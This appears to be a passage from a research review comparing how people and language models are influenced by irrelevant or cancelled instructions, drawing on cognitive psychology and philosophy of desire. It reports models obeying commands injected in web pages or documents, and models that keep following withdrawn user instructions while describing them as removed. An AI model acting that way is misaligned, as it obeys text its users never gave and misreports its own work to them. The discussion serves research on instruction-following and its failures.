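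Models also follow a formatting rule less often when they have more to do. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026), adding one arithmetic problem to a request lowered compliance with the rule from 86% to 84% in o4-mini, from 89% to 79% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 89% to 82% in Llama-3.3-70B. Adding the rule also lowered accuracy on such problems by 3 to 11 percentage points. Mittal also reports that o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule, so the rule alone did not cause the drop.

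These results resemble the slowing in people who are looking out for a cue. They do not show whether load changes the influence of an instruction that the model should ignore. In people, a memory load sometimes removes that influence. Researchers could test this in models by adding a second task to Su and colleagues' documents with stray remarks.

Some people and some models still act on an instruction after it is cancelled, but the published rates aren't directly comparable. The human studies report the share of people who make at least one error, while the studies of relapse in models report the share of programs or rules with a relapse. People seem to find an instruction easier to drop if they carried it out before it was cancelled. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is also true of models.

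In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related case in which a user mentions a risk, such as a disabled security setting, and the model should bring it up at the right moment. In some conversations the user dealt with the risk first, for example by restoring the setting, so the model should not have mentioned it. GPT-5.2 handled only 43% of these conversations correctly without reasoning and 44% with a high level of reasoning. When the risk was still present, reasoning raised its accuracy from 90% to 98%.

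Nobody had told GPT-5.2 to give a reminder, so these reminders are not relapses. The model may have tended to give an unnecessary reminder rather than risk missing a needed one, like the student who pressed Q because it was "better safe than sorry". More reasoning would not correct such a tendency.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that when a habit conflicts with the required response, people become more accurate if they have longer to process the stimulus. But in the studies that Möschl and colleagues reviewed, extra time to suppress the response to a cancelled instruction did not reduce errors. Reasoning also had mixed effects in Qwen3 models, making some more likely to resist stray remarks and others less likely. Written reasoning differs from extra time because it adds text to the model's context, and that text may repeat the unwanted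 instruction.

### Why Stroop interference is a different effect

The best-known direct comparisons use the Stroop task, in which the habit of reading a word competes with a new instruction to name its ink colour. In the inducer-diagnostic procedure, both rules are new, and one is for a later task. A model could therefore show strong Stroop interference but be unaffected by an instruction for a later task, or the reverse.

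Practice still matters to both effects, since it also strengthened the interference from new rules in the experiment by Wenke and colleagues. In a model, practice could correspond to training, which changes the parameters, or to examples in the context, which leave them unchanged.

Models can follow examples in the context instead of an instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) describes conversations in which a user gives an instruction and up to 50 scripted assistant replies follow a different pattern. Across 13 models, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) found that earlier tasks in a conversation can harm performance on a new one, but the model had performed those tasks, not just read instructions for them.

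*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that instructions and examples also work partly through different attention heads. Everaert and colleagues suspected a similar difference in people, but the resemblance is loose because the model finding concerns parts of a network and the human finding concerns the absence of a brain wave.

### Stroop and flanker results

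Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the Stroop task, a label stated the colour and the model had to report it while ignoring the word:

| | Correct when word and colour agree | Correct when they conflict | Answers with the word when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
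| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

Conflict lowered accuracy by about 37 percentage points in models and 5 in people. Models answered with the word 33 percentage points more often than people did. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was only 9 points, and four of the nine did so more often than people.

The text version removes what makes the task hard for people. A person reads the word but sees the colour, and reading is the more practised skill. A model reads both, so training may not favour the word in the same way. Models might instead have reported the wrong label. A model that misunderstood the task and always gave the word would be right when word and colour agreed and wrong when they conflicted. If three in eight models did this and the rest never gave the word, the average would be 37.5%, almost the same as the 37.6% in the table. Hou and colleagues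 also did not test people on the text version, so some of the difference between people and models may come from the difference between the tasks.

In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) used pictures of coloured words, which are closer to the original task. The model had to name the colours of two words in each picture. Two of the 13 models made no errors. In 12 of the 13, a conflict in the first word raised the model's confidence in the right colour for a second conflicting word. People also do better on a conflict that follows another conflict, which psychologists usually explain as an increase in control.

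One small model named the second colour wrongly 17.5% of the time after a first word without conflict, but 2.5% after a first word with conflict. As Hu acknowledges, the first conflict may just clarify the task. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming, whereas "red" in green ink has a different answer for each task. When Hu switched off a group of features in the model's later layers, the two error rates rose to 59% and 21%, while the model named colours without conflict about as well as before. These features therefore help the model choose between a word and its colour, whether or not a first conflict reduces errors by clarifying the task.

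Associations from training also interfere with following instructions in some commercial models. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of the association test in which people sort words into paired categories, such as gender and career. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the sorting rule 8.6 percentage points less often when the pairing went against the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero in GPT-5.

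The flanker task comes closer to a test of fresh instructions, because its rules can be new. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) told six models to answer "A" if the middle letter of a row was X or C and "L" if it was B or V. The models were almost always right when the outer letters called for the same answer as the middle one, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the outer letters called for the other answer. People are right about 93% to 96% of the time when the letters conflict. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the correct answer a lower probability if the outer letters conflicted with it, which resembles people's slow but correct responses.

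However, a model that guessed between "A" and "L" would be right half the time. When all the letters call for the same answer, it can answer correctly without finding the middle one. De Langis and colleagues accept that the models may have had trouble with the idea of the centre. Like the flanker experiments on new instructions in people, this experiment used rules for the present task, so it does not test whether rules for a later task interfere.

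### Repeated words and familiar meanings

Ren and Wang studied *repetition priming*, the tendency to process a word more easily after meeting it before. They compared seven *base models*, which have had no instruction tuning, with eight instruction-tuned ones. The models classified words as living or nonliving, and each target word came up four times with 1 to 15 other words in between. The measure was

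priming = log [P(correct) / P(incorrect)] at a later appearance − the same quantity at the first appearance

By the fourth appearance, priming was between 5.0 and 6.9 in all the base models, regardless of how many words came between appearances. It was weaker in most of the instruction-tuned models and usually faded with distance. In two of them, repetition made the correct answer less likely. Forty people did a similar task with ten of the words. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 ms, and the benefit faded with distance but never reversed.

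Ren and Wang describe the base models as automatic, the instruction-tuned ones as controlled and people as a mixture. This description depends on what "automatic" means, because the researchers did not ask anyone to ignore the earlier appearances and so did not test whether the effect is hard to stop. Much of the effect may also come from models copying their earlier answers, which were in the context. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, priming in the base models fell to about 15% of its former size.

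Ren and Wang also ran a test that comes closer to a superseded instruction. They had models practise one set of labels, such as A for living things, and then reversed the labels. Three of the seven base models did reliably better on practised words than on new ones, and the instruction-tuned models showed no reliable effect. If the old rule had persisted, the models should have done worse on practised words, so familiarity with the words seems to have helped some base models more than the old labels hindered them. The researchers did not report this test in people.

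Wang (2026) reversed the usual arrangement, testing how an old association affects a fresh instruction. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), a prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is now "forest", but the usual meaning favours "hospital". The control prompt defines a bland word such as "class" as "forest" and is otherwise the same. The interference is

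interference = mean log [P(forest) / P(hospital)] after the control prompts − log [P(forest) / P(hospital)] after the conflicting prompt

Average interference was positive in all 11 models tested, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. Even larger interference need not change a model's answer. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct assigned the right word, "forest", about 17 million times the probability of the familiar word, "hospital", after the control prompts and about 3,000 times after the conflicting one. This drop corresponds to interference of 8.6 nats.

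The interference was generally larger when the model had a stronger prior preference for the familiar word, except when the definition swapped a word with its opposite. This fits the idea that long training causes the interference, as in the Stroop effect. But the study measures how well a model follows a definition it should follow, whereas the instruction-based congruency effect comes from a rule people should not be applying yet. Wang's control is still useful for studying that effect, because it keeps both possible answers the same and changes only the source of the conflict.

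### Did people evolve to follow instructions?

*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes that evolution did for people what instruction tuning does for language models. On this view, people have an inherited readiness to act on what others tell them, which lets them do a new task correctly on the first attempt. The position paper presents no new experiments and relies on earlier comparisons with animals.

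Macaques often need many practice trials to learn a simple stimulus-response rule, while people can act on one as soon as they hear it. Children copy even the unnecessary steps of an adult's demonstration, whereas chimpanzees skip them. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and puppies do so better than young wolves of a similar age. Kumar takes this as a sign that selection can produce a readiness to follow at least simple signals.

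People differ from macaques in language, general intelligence and upbringing, and the comparisons do not separate such a readiness from these. The bonobo Kanzi, another of Kumar's examples, carried out dozens of simple English commands, although bonobos did not evolve to follow English. Experience can therefore produce some ability to follow instructions. Copying a demonstration and following a pointing hand also differ from turning a sentence into a rule.

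The comparison with instruction tuning is imperfect because developers tune a model that has already learned language, whereas evolution shaped people before any of them had learned a word. Tuning may also add little ability. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) cites evidence that the performance of tuned models correlates with that of their base models, and concludes that tuning does not greatly change what a model can do. The correlation is weak evidence, because tuning could raise every model's score without changing their order. If the conclusion is right, tuning mainly makes an existing ability easier to use, and the corresponding human ability would need another explanation.

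Kumar's hypothesis is about how people follow instructions, and it explains little about when instructions they should ignore influence them. A strong version, in which people prepare to act on every instruction they read, conflicts with the 2012 experiment by Liefooghe and colleagues, in which merely memorising the rules caused no interference. Memorising was later found to be sometimes enough to cause interference, so a weaker version, in which people often but not always prepare to act on what they read, is still possible.

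Kumar predicts that, if the hypothesis is right, disrupting the front of the brain while people read an instruction should make it harder to set up a new task but should not affect well-practised ones. This result would not distinguish the hypothesis from the view that people learn to follow instructions during childhood, because both are compatible with the same brain areas being involved. Kumar also suggests giving people and instruction-tuned models the same new tasks, and looking for evidence in toddlers. The toddler evidence would be more informative if it showed the readiness before much teaching could have taken place.

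### A matched experiment

No published study appears to have given a language model the inducer-diagnostic task, though a text version would be easy to build. Researchers could tell the model that it will later see words marked "green" and must then answer "left" for *dax* and "right" for *wug*. For words marked "black", it must use only the symbol beside the word, answering "left" for a star and "right" for a circle. If the model is then shown a black *dax* with a circle, the correct answer is "right", but the item is incongruent because the green rule assigns "left" to *dax*. A black *dax* with a star is congruent.

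Each conversation would use new made-up words and contain a single black item, so the model would have no earlier answers that could serve as accidental practice. Researchers would swap the answers between words and between symbols so that a general preference for "left" could not produce the effect. In a copy of the conversation, the model would receive a green word instead, to test whether it can apply the later rule. Models would also have to do the black task almost perfectly when there is no later rule, to avoid the doubts about the flanker results.

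The measure could be

effect = mean log [P(correct) / P(other answer)] on congruent items − the same mean on incongruent items

If a model choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 99.9% on congruent items and 99% on incongruent ones, the effect in log-odds is 6.9 − 4.6 = 2.3 nats, although accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. For commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable, researchers would have to estimate the effect by counting errors over thousands of conversations.

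The comparison would need several versions of the text about *dax* and "left":

| Version | What the model reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apply later | The rule, which the model will use for green words | The basic effect |
| Repeat later | The same rule, which the model will only have to repeat | Whether the model must expect to act on it |
| For someone else | The same rule, for another assistant that will handle the green words | Whether it matters who the rule is for |
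| Cancelled | The rule, then a statement that no green words will come | Whether the influence survives cancellation |
| Mere pairing | A sentence of the same length saying that *dax* is in the left column of a list | Whether seeing the words together is enough |
| No pairing | A statement that *dax* will appear, with no answer attached | Whether a familiar word alone has an effect |

The last version follows *On the Assimilation of Instructions*, in which people saw a third word with no assigned response. They learned that it would appear in the present task, so that all the words were equally familiar. Because *dax* has no answer attached in this version, no items are congruent or incongruent, and researchers would compare the version's average result with those of the others. People should do all six versions with the same text on a screen to avoid the mismatch in the Stroop comparison.

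The analogy would gain support if a rule to be applied later had a clearly larger effect than a mere pairing, and if the other versions weakened the effect in the same order in people and models. It would lose support if a mere pairing worked just as well in models but not in people. The model would then probably be reusing words that had appeared together, as in contextual entrainment, rather than preparing to act. The analogy would also fail if the effect in models were equally strong whether the rule was for them to follow, for someone else to follow or only to be repeated, while the effect in people depended on what they expected to do.

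A large effect would need a closer look, because a model might misinterpret which rule applies to black words. It would then assign high probability to wrong answers under some wordings and show no effect under others. A small drop in the probability of the right answer under nearly all wordings would be more like the small delays in people.

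## Are instructions installed dispositions or endorsed goals?

If a system has given up an instruction but is still influenced by it, the instruction must have left behind something other than an endorsed goal. But we can't tell from this leftover influence, or *residue*, what guided the system while the instruction was in force. The coding assistant may have defined `audit_log` because it had adopted the user's aim, because each new task triggered a tendency to write that function, or both. Several philosophical distinctions help separate these possibilities.

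### Dispositions and what hides them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simple definition that an object has a disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For example, a fragile glass would break if someone struck it.

This definition has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive the blow, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing is a *mask*, which blocks the effect and leaves the disposition in place. A *fink* changes the disposition itself at the critical moment, like a device that makes a live wire dead whenever something is about to touch it. A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. A foam dish is not fragile, but it would still break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound enough to tear it apart.

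All three have counterparts in the experiments on models. Zhu's reminder that the user had revoked a demand may work like packing, which holds back a tendency without removing it. Software that deletes the old demand before the model writes its program works more like a fink. A model that returns JSON because a memo contains a table mimics obedience to the instruction "output as JSON".

A model that stops defining `audit_log` after the instruction is withdrawn may still be disposed to define it. Likewise, people who never press Q after that instruction is cancelled may still be disposed to press it if they respond slowly to the old cue.

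The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold instead that the wrapped glass has no disposition to break when struck, only one to break when struck without packing. David Lewis tied dispositions to an object's intrinsic properties, such as the structure of the glass. His view raises a difficulty for models, because reading an instruction does not change their parameters, and the same model with an empty context has no tendency to define `audit_log`. An instruction can therefore install a disposition only in a model together with its context.

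### Desires, endorsement and plans

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*, an idea they trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief is like a receipt, which is wrong if it does not match what is in the basket. A desire is like a shopping list, because if the basket does not match the list, the shopper changes the basket. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) explains the difference by what each state tends to do. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the person perceives that it is unfulfilled, and to lead them to fulfil it.

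By this standard, an assistant with the goal of including `audit_log` should add the function to a draft that lacks it. An assistant with only a prepared reflex might write the function at the usual point in a program but not add it later if it were missing. Researchers could test this by deleting the function from a half-finished draft and seeing whether the model restores it.

A person can have a desire without endorsing it. Harry Frankfurt (1971) described an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt called a wish about which desire should lead to action a *second-order volition*. On his theory, this addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants (Pomona College course notes). A *wanton* has no second-order volitions, and "he does not care about his will" (Frankfurt, quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi).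 A wanton can still reason well about how to get what he wants, so a model's skill in carrying out an instruction does not show that the model endorses it.

Intending to do something involves a commitment that wanting to do it does not. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. Someone who decides to fly to Rome on Tuesday looks for a hotel and turns down a meeting that day, while someone who would merely like to see Rome hasn't decided anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that an intention is therefore more than the strongest desire, and Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* rejects attempts to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs.

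Plans are useful only if people do not constantly reconsider them, so it can be rational to stick to one for a while. A traveller need not reconsider a trip whenever hotel prices rise slightly, but has to decide again if the airline cancels the flight. A user who explicitly withdraws a specific instruction gives an assistant an equally clear reason to reconsider.

### What triggers behaviour and what structures it

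Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the heating, rather than the washing machine, because someone wired the system that way.

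Ludwig adds that a cause is structuring only in relation to a particular effect and background condition. The same instruction can therefore be a structuring cause or a triggering one. "If N, press left" structures a person's response, and the N triggers it. The `audit_log` rule likewise structures what the assistant does when a new programming task arrives. But the stray line in the memo is part of the trigger, and instruction tuning structured the model to respond to such lines.

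Dretske used this distinction to explain how beliefs can cause behaviour. On his account, an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over some behaviour because of what it indicates about the world. Ludwig objects that a person who came into existence five minutes ago could act for reasons without any history of learning. He also points out that no belief leads to one kind of behaviour by itself. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want.

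A goal should be equally flexible. A state that makes a model write `audit_log` in every program, whatever else is in its context, works more like the thermostat.

### Acting against one's own beliefs

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) describes borrowing cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While thanking him and explaining this, she searched her bag for the wallet so that she could put the cash away. She had not forgotten where the wallet was.

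Gendler attributes such behaviour to an *alief*, a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and impulses to act, which a person's surroundings or thoughts can trigger. Aliefs can conflict with beliefs. For example, visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but many hesitate to step onto it.

In another of Gendler's examples, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then put a label reading "not sodium cyanide, not poison" on one and a sugar label on the other. They were reluctant to drink from the first bottle, although the label was true and they had put it there themselves. Gendler concludes that an alief does not require a person to accept anything as true. The word "cyanide" can have an effect even when it is negated, much as a prohibition can bring up the word it forbids.

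An alief might explain why a student "automatically" hit Q after the instruction to do so was cancelled. The concept is harder to apply to language models, because Gendler describes aliefs as states in the brain of a conscious subject and says they typically involve feelings, though she allows that some may lack an obvious one. Even if a model's relapse counted as an alief, the label would describe the mismatch between the model's comment and its code without explaining it.

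Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, explains such conflicts without positing a new kind of mental state. He discusses a person who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions suggest otherwise. He thinks it is not quite right to say that she has the belief or that she lacks it, and that such beliefs may change only gradually and with effort. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, argues that whether to ascribe a belief in these cases depends on the context. If beliefs can change by degrees, people may also give up goals by degrees, and a sincere change of mind may only start that process.

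### The argument from residue

The case for installed dispositions runs as follows:

1. An endorsed goal stops guiding a system's behaviour once the system gives the goal up.
2. Some people and models give up an instruction when someone withdraws it.
3. In some of these cases, the instruction goes on guiding their behaviour.
4. Therefore, what the instruction put in place is at least partly something other than an endorsed goal.

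The first premise is nearly true by definition, because an aim that an agent has given up is no longer its aim. But pursuing one goal can lead an agent to adopt another that supports the same behavior. A student who gives up plans to become a doctor may keep studying biology because they have come to enjoy it. Similarly, an assistant could drop the user's rule but keep adding logging functions because it now treats them as good style. This is an unlikely explanation of Zhu's results, since the cancelled functions did not help with the task.

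It is harder to show that a system has given up the instruction. In people the evidence is fairly good, since nearly all of Scullin and Bugg's students said they believed the Q task was over. In models, the best evidence comes from Varshney and Yadav's trained Llama model, which usually listed the withdrawn rules correctly but still followed some of them. The correct lists show that the model had the information that a rule no longer applied, but not that it had ever adopted the rule as a goal or had since given that goal up.

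There is good evidence that withdrawn instructions keep guiding the behaviour of small models, but in Zhu's experiment two stronger models never relapsed into following them. The argument therefore applies at most to some people and some models.

Even where the argument succeeds, its conclusion is modest. Gendler had presumably put money in her wallet many times because she wanted to keep it safe. Her futile search for the wallet does not show that she had been acting on a reflex, because pursuing a goal can create a habit that outlasts it. The students who first pressed Q after the instruction was cancelled had no such habit, but preparing to press it may have linked the response to the cue. A person can acquire a disposition while following an instruction as a goal.

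The amount of influence that remains after an instruction is cancelled also does not show whether the instruction was a disposition or an endorsed goal. In Zhu's experiments, cancellation removed most of the instruction's influence on Qwen3-8B, which is compatible with both. The part that disappeared could have come from an endorsed goal and the rest from a disposition. But the part that disappeared could also have come from a disposition, because the model may tend to define the function unless a later message cancels the instruction, just as a thermostat controls the heating until someone switches it off.

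### A false belief about who is asking

Probes of models' internal activity suggest that a model that obeys a command in a web page may have mistaken it for the user's command. The model could then have an endorsed goal of doing what the user wants and be wrong only about what that is. Similarly, a model that keeps following a withdrawn instruction could be wrong about which rules are still in force.

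This explanation needs an account of what counts as a belief. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, an internal state that counts as a belief should usually be accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different domains and help to guide output. Suppose a model obeys a web page as if the user had written it, but correctly names the web page when asked where the command came from. The state behind its obedience would not fit with its answer, so "false belief" would be a poor description. The description would be much more convincing if the model also gave the wrong source when asked, and stopped obeying once corrected.

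### A reasonable guess about what the user wants

A model may also follow a stray request because the user might want it to. Suppose a document contains a request for a numbered list. Let p be the probability that the user wants one, g the benefit if they do, and c the cost if they do not. Following the request is then worthwhile if

p × g > (1 − p) × c

If an unwanted list does half as much harm as a wanted one does good, the model should write the list whenever the probability that the user wants it is above one third. Sending a private file to a stranger against the user's wishes would do far more harm, so the model should refuse unless it is almost certain that the user agrees. This fits the finding by McCauley and colleagues that models resist injected requests to disclose information more often than requests to change the format.

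This explanation fits explicit cancellations less well. Once a user has cancelled a function by name, there is little reason to think they still want it, yet Qwen3-8B sometimes defined it anyway, even after a further reminder. A guess about what the user wanted could still explain this, but it would have to be a bad one.

### Is a desire itself a disposition?

The contrast between dispositions and goals may be false. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

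In its simplest form, this theory implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version, which Smith defended, in which a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about the thing desired. Someone who wants a mango may go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend. Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to this version, in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and becomes so nervous that this belief makes them serve that way. The player has the disposition but does not want to double fault. Ashwell (2014) suggests that newer work on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions behind such objections.

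Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, or to learning. In Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation, so on this view an instruction it has just read apparently could not become a desire, however well the model followed it.

Even if desires are dispositions, dispositions differ in how broad they are and what they respond to. A tendency to write the same function whenever a programming task arrives is narrow. It would be much more like a goal if the model tended to find some way of recording who used the program, tried another method when the usual one failed, and stopped when it had good reason to. Endorsed goals may therefore be one kind of disposition among many.

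### If-then plans as a test case

To test whether a plan works like a habit, psychologists have changed what people want. In *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, van Timmeren and de Wit (2022) studied *implementation intentions*, plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Some researchers call these plans "instant habits" because they seem to link a response to a cue without practice.

Legrand and colleagues (2017) had earlier found that people kept to such plans when this took extra time or exposed them to unpleasant noise, but not when it cost them money. People seem to have been weighing reasons, although punishment also gradually weakens habits. A stricter test changes the value of the outcome and gives people no feedback, so they have to adjust using what they already know.

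In van Timmeren and de Wit's game, ice-cream vans crossed a screen, and students had 600 ms to decide whether to press the space bar to collect the ice cream. Eight vans carried four kinds of ice cream, with two vans for each kind. Before each block, a screen showed which two kinds would earn points and which two would lose them. During training, the correct response to each van never changed, so a student could learn to press for certain vans without thinking about the ice cream.

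After 12 blocks, the students did another 24, each of which began with reading plans aloud. The if-then plans named the van ("If I see this van, then I will press"), and the goal plans named the ice cream ("For this ice cream, I will press"). In the final test, banners hid the ice creams, and in each block half the vans called for a different response from the one the students had learned. If if-then plans create habits, they should do the most harm on these changed vans:

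habit cost = (accuracy on unchanged vans − accuracy on changed vans) after if-then plans − the same difference after goal plans

In the first study, 29 students used if-then plans and 31 used goal plans. Both groups were less accurate on changed vans, so the training had made their responses less flexible, but the drop was about the same size in each. The if-then group did worse whenever the correct response was to press, whether or not the van had changed. In the second study, 30 students used if-then plans for half the vans and goal plans for the other half. If-then plans lowered accuracy overall, but again the loss was not reliably greater on changed vans.

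The students had also learned less about which ice cream a van sold when they had an if-then plan for that van. In the second study, their median score for this knowledge, which combined correct answers with confidence, was 57% for vans with if-then plans and 93% for vans with goal plans. Students who knew less also did worse in the test. Van Timmeren and de Wit conclude that if-then plans made people less flexible because they learned less about outcomes, not because the plans created stronger links between the vans and the responses.

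The evidence against a habit effect is weak. In the first study, a statistical comparison favoured no effect by a factor of only 1.7, and in the second it favoured neither side. Poor knowledge of outcomes should have done more harm on changed vans, where students could not rely on the response they had learned. The researchers suggest that students tried to work out the ice cream for every van in the test. There was no group without plans, so it is unclear whether if-then plans did harm, goal plans helped, or both. In the second study, the researchers excluded eight people who had done badly on changed vans with goal plans but applied no such rule to vans with if-then plans, which may have made goal plans look better than they were.

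The design is still a useful example to follow. If the researchers had tested only the changed vans, the lower accuracy after if-then plans would have looked like the effect of a habit. The results for the unchanged vans and the knowledge test suggested another explanation. Similarly, a language model that fails after its instructions change may have lost track of what the user wants, even if the old instruction has no particular influence on it.

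### Tests for language models

The philosophical accounts and the study of if-then plans suggest five tests:

| Test | What researchers vary | Expected from an endorsed goal | Expected from a narrow disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Whether the user has withdrawn the instruction | The behaviour stops, however the user words the withdrawal | The behaviour continues, or stops only after certain wordings |
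| Source | Who gives the instruction, in the same words | The model follows people entitled to direct it | The model responds to the wording, whoever wrote it |
| Outcome value | Whether the instruction still serves its purpose | The model stops or asks the user | The behaviour continues |
| Reasons | How strong the reasons against following it are | Stronger reasons have more effect | Only familiar warning phrases have an effect |
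| Self-report | Whether the model's account matches its behaviour | They usually match | They may differ |

The experiments on relapse and role labels test how models respond to an instruction being withdrawn and to who gave it. They do not test whether a model responds when an instruction loses its purpose but nobody withdraws it.

Researchers could test this by giving a coding assistant two rules. The user asks for `audit_log` in every program because an auditing service needs it, and for `sanitize_args` because a web form needs it, and adds that neither function has any other use. Later the user mentions that the auditing service has closed. In half of the conversations, the web form closes instead. The measure is then

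sensitivity = P(model defines the function, while its purpose remains) − P(model defines the function, after its purpose has lapsed)

If a model defined a function in 95% of programs while it was needed and in 20% after its purpose had lapsed, the sensitivity would be 75 percentage points. The function that was still needed would be the unchanged case. In a copy of each conversation, the researchers would ask what each function was for and whether anything still needed it. If the model often answered wrongly, its failures might come from not knowing these facts, as in the study of if-then plans.

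A conscientious programmer might also keep including the function until the user withdrew the rule. If the model asks whether the function is still necessary, researchers should therefore count that as a sign of sensitivity. They could also compare the model with people who receive the same messages.

To test sensitivity to reasons, researchers could add a fact that counts weakly or strongly against the instruction. If the instruction concerns a function, for example, the fact might be that the function slows the program slightly or that it stores patients' names illegally. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would serve as a control. Researchers should word the facts plainly, without terms such as "danger" or "prohibited", so that the model has to work out why they matter. Even a model that weighed these reasons well could be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent with no preferences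 about its own motives, because the test does not measure such preferences.

Self-reports are most informative as predictions of what a model will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models, and that these beliefs help predict their choices in decision problems. This may not extend to withdrawn instructions, since models have described a function as removed while defining it. Researchers could ask a model how likely it is to define a cancelled function, then count how often it defines one. If the model said 2% but defined the function in 13% of programs, its report would leave out most of the old instruction's influence.

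### Would passing these tests show that a model has goals?

Philosophers disagree about how much behaviour can show about a system's beliefs and desires. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, if a model passed all five tests, there would be a strong case that it had an endorsed goal.

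*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from other theories. It argues that *language agents*, which use a language model to act on beliefs and plans stored as text, can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories, though perhaps not under one that requires a human-like internal organisation. A chatbot that has just read one instruction is a less clear case, because it may have no stored plans.

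In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. But representing an instruction would not be enough to make it a goal, because a model also represents commands that it refuses to follow.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but notes that inconsistent responses to different prompts would count against this. One such inconsistency would be a model dropping a rule after one wording of a cancellation but still following it after another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's words could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds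 of intentions, which they consider implausible. If they are right, a model might pass every behavioural test and still not mean what it wrote about its goals.

Developers can use the tests without settling this dispute. If a model stops writing `audit_log` once it reads that the auditing service has closed, users only need to tell it about such changes. If it keeps writing `audit_log`, the surrounding software has to find and delete the outdated rule.
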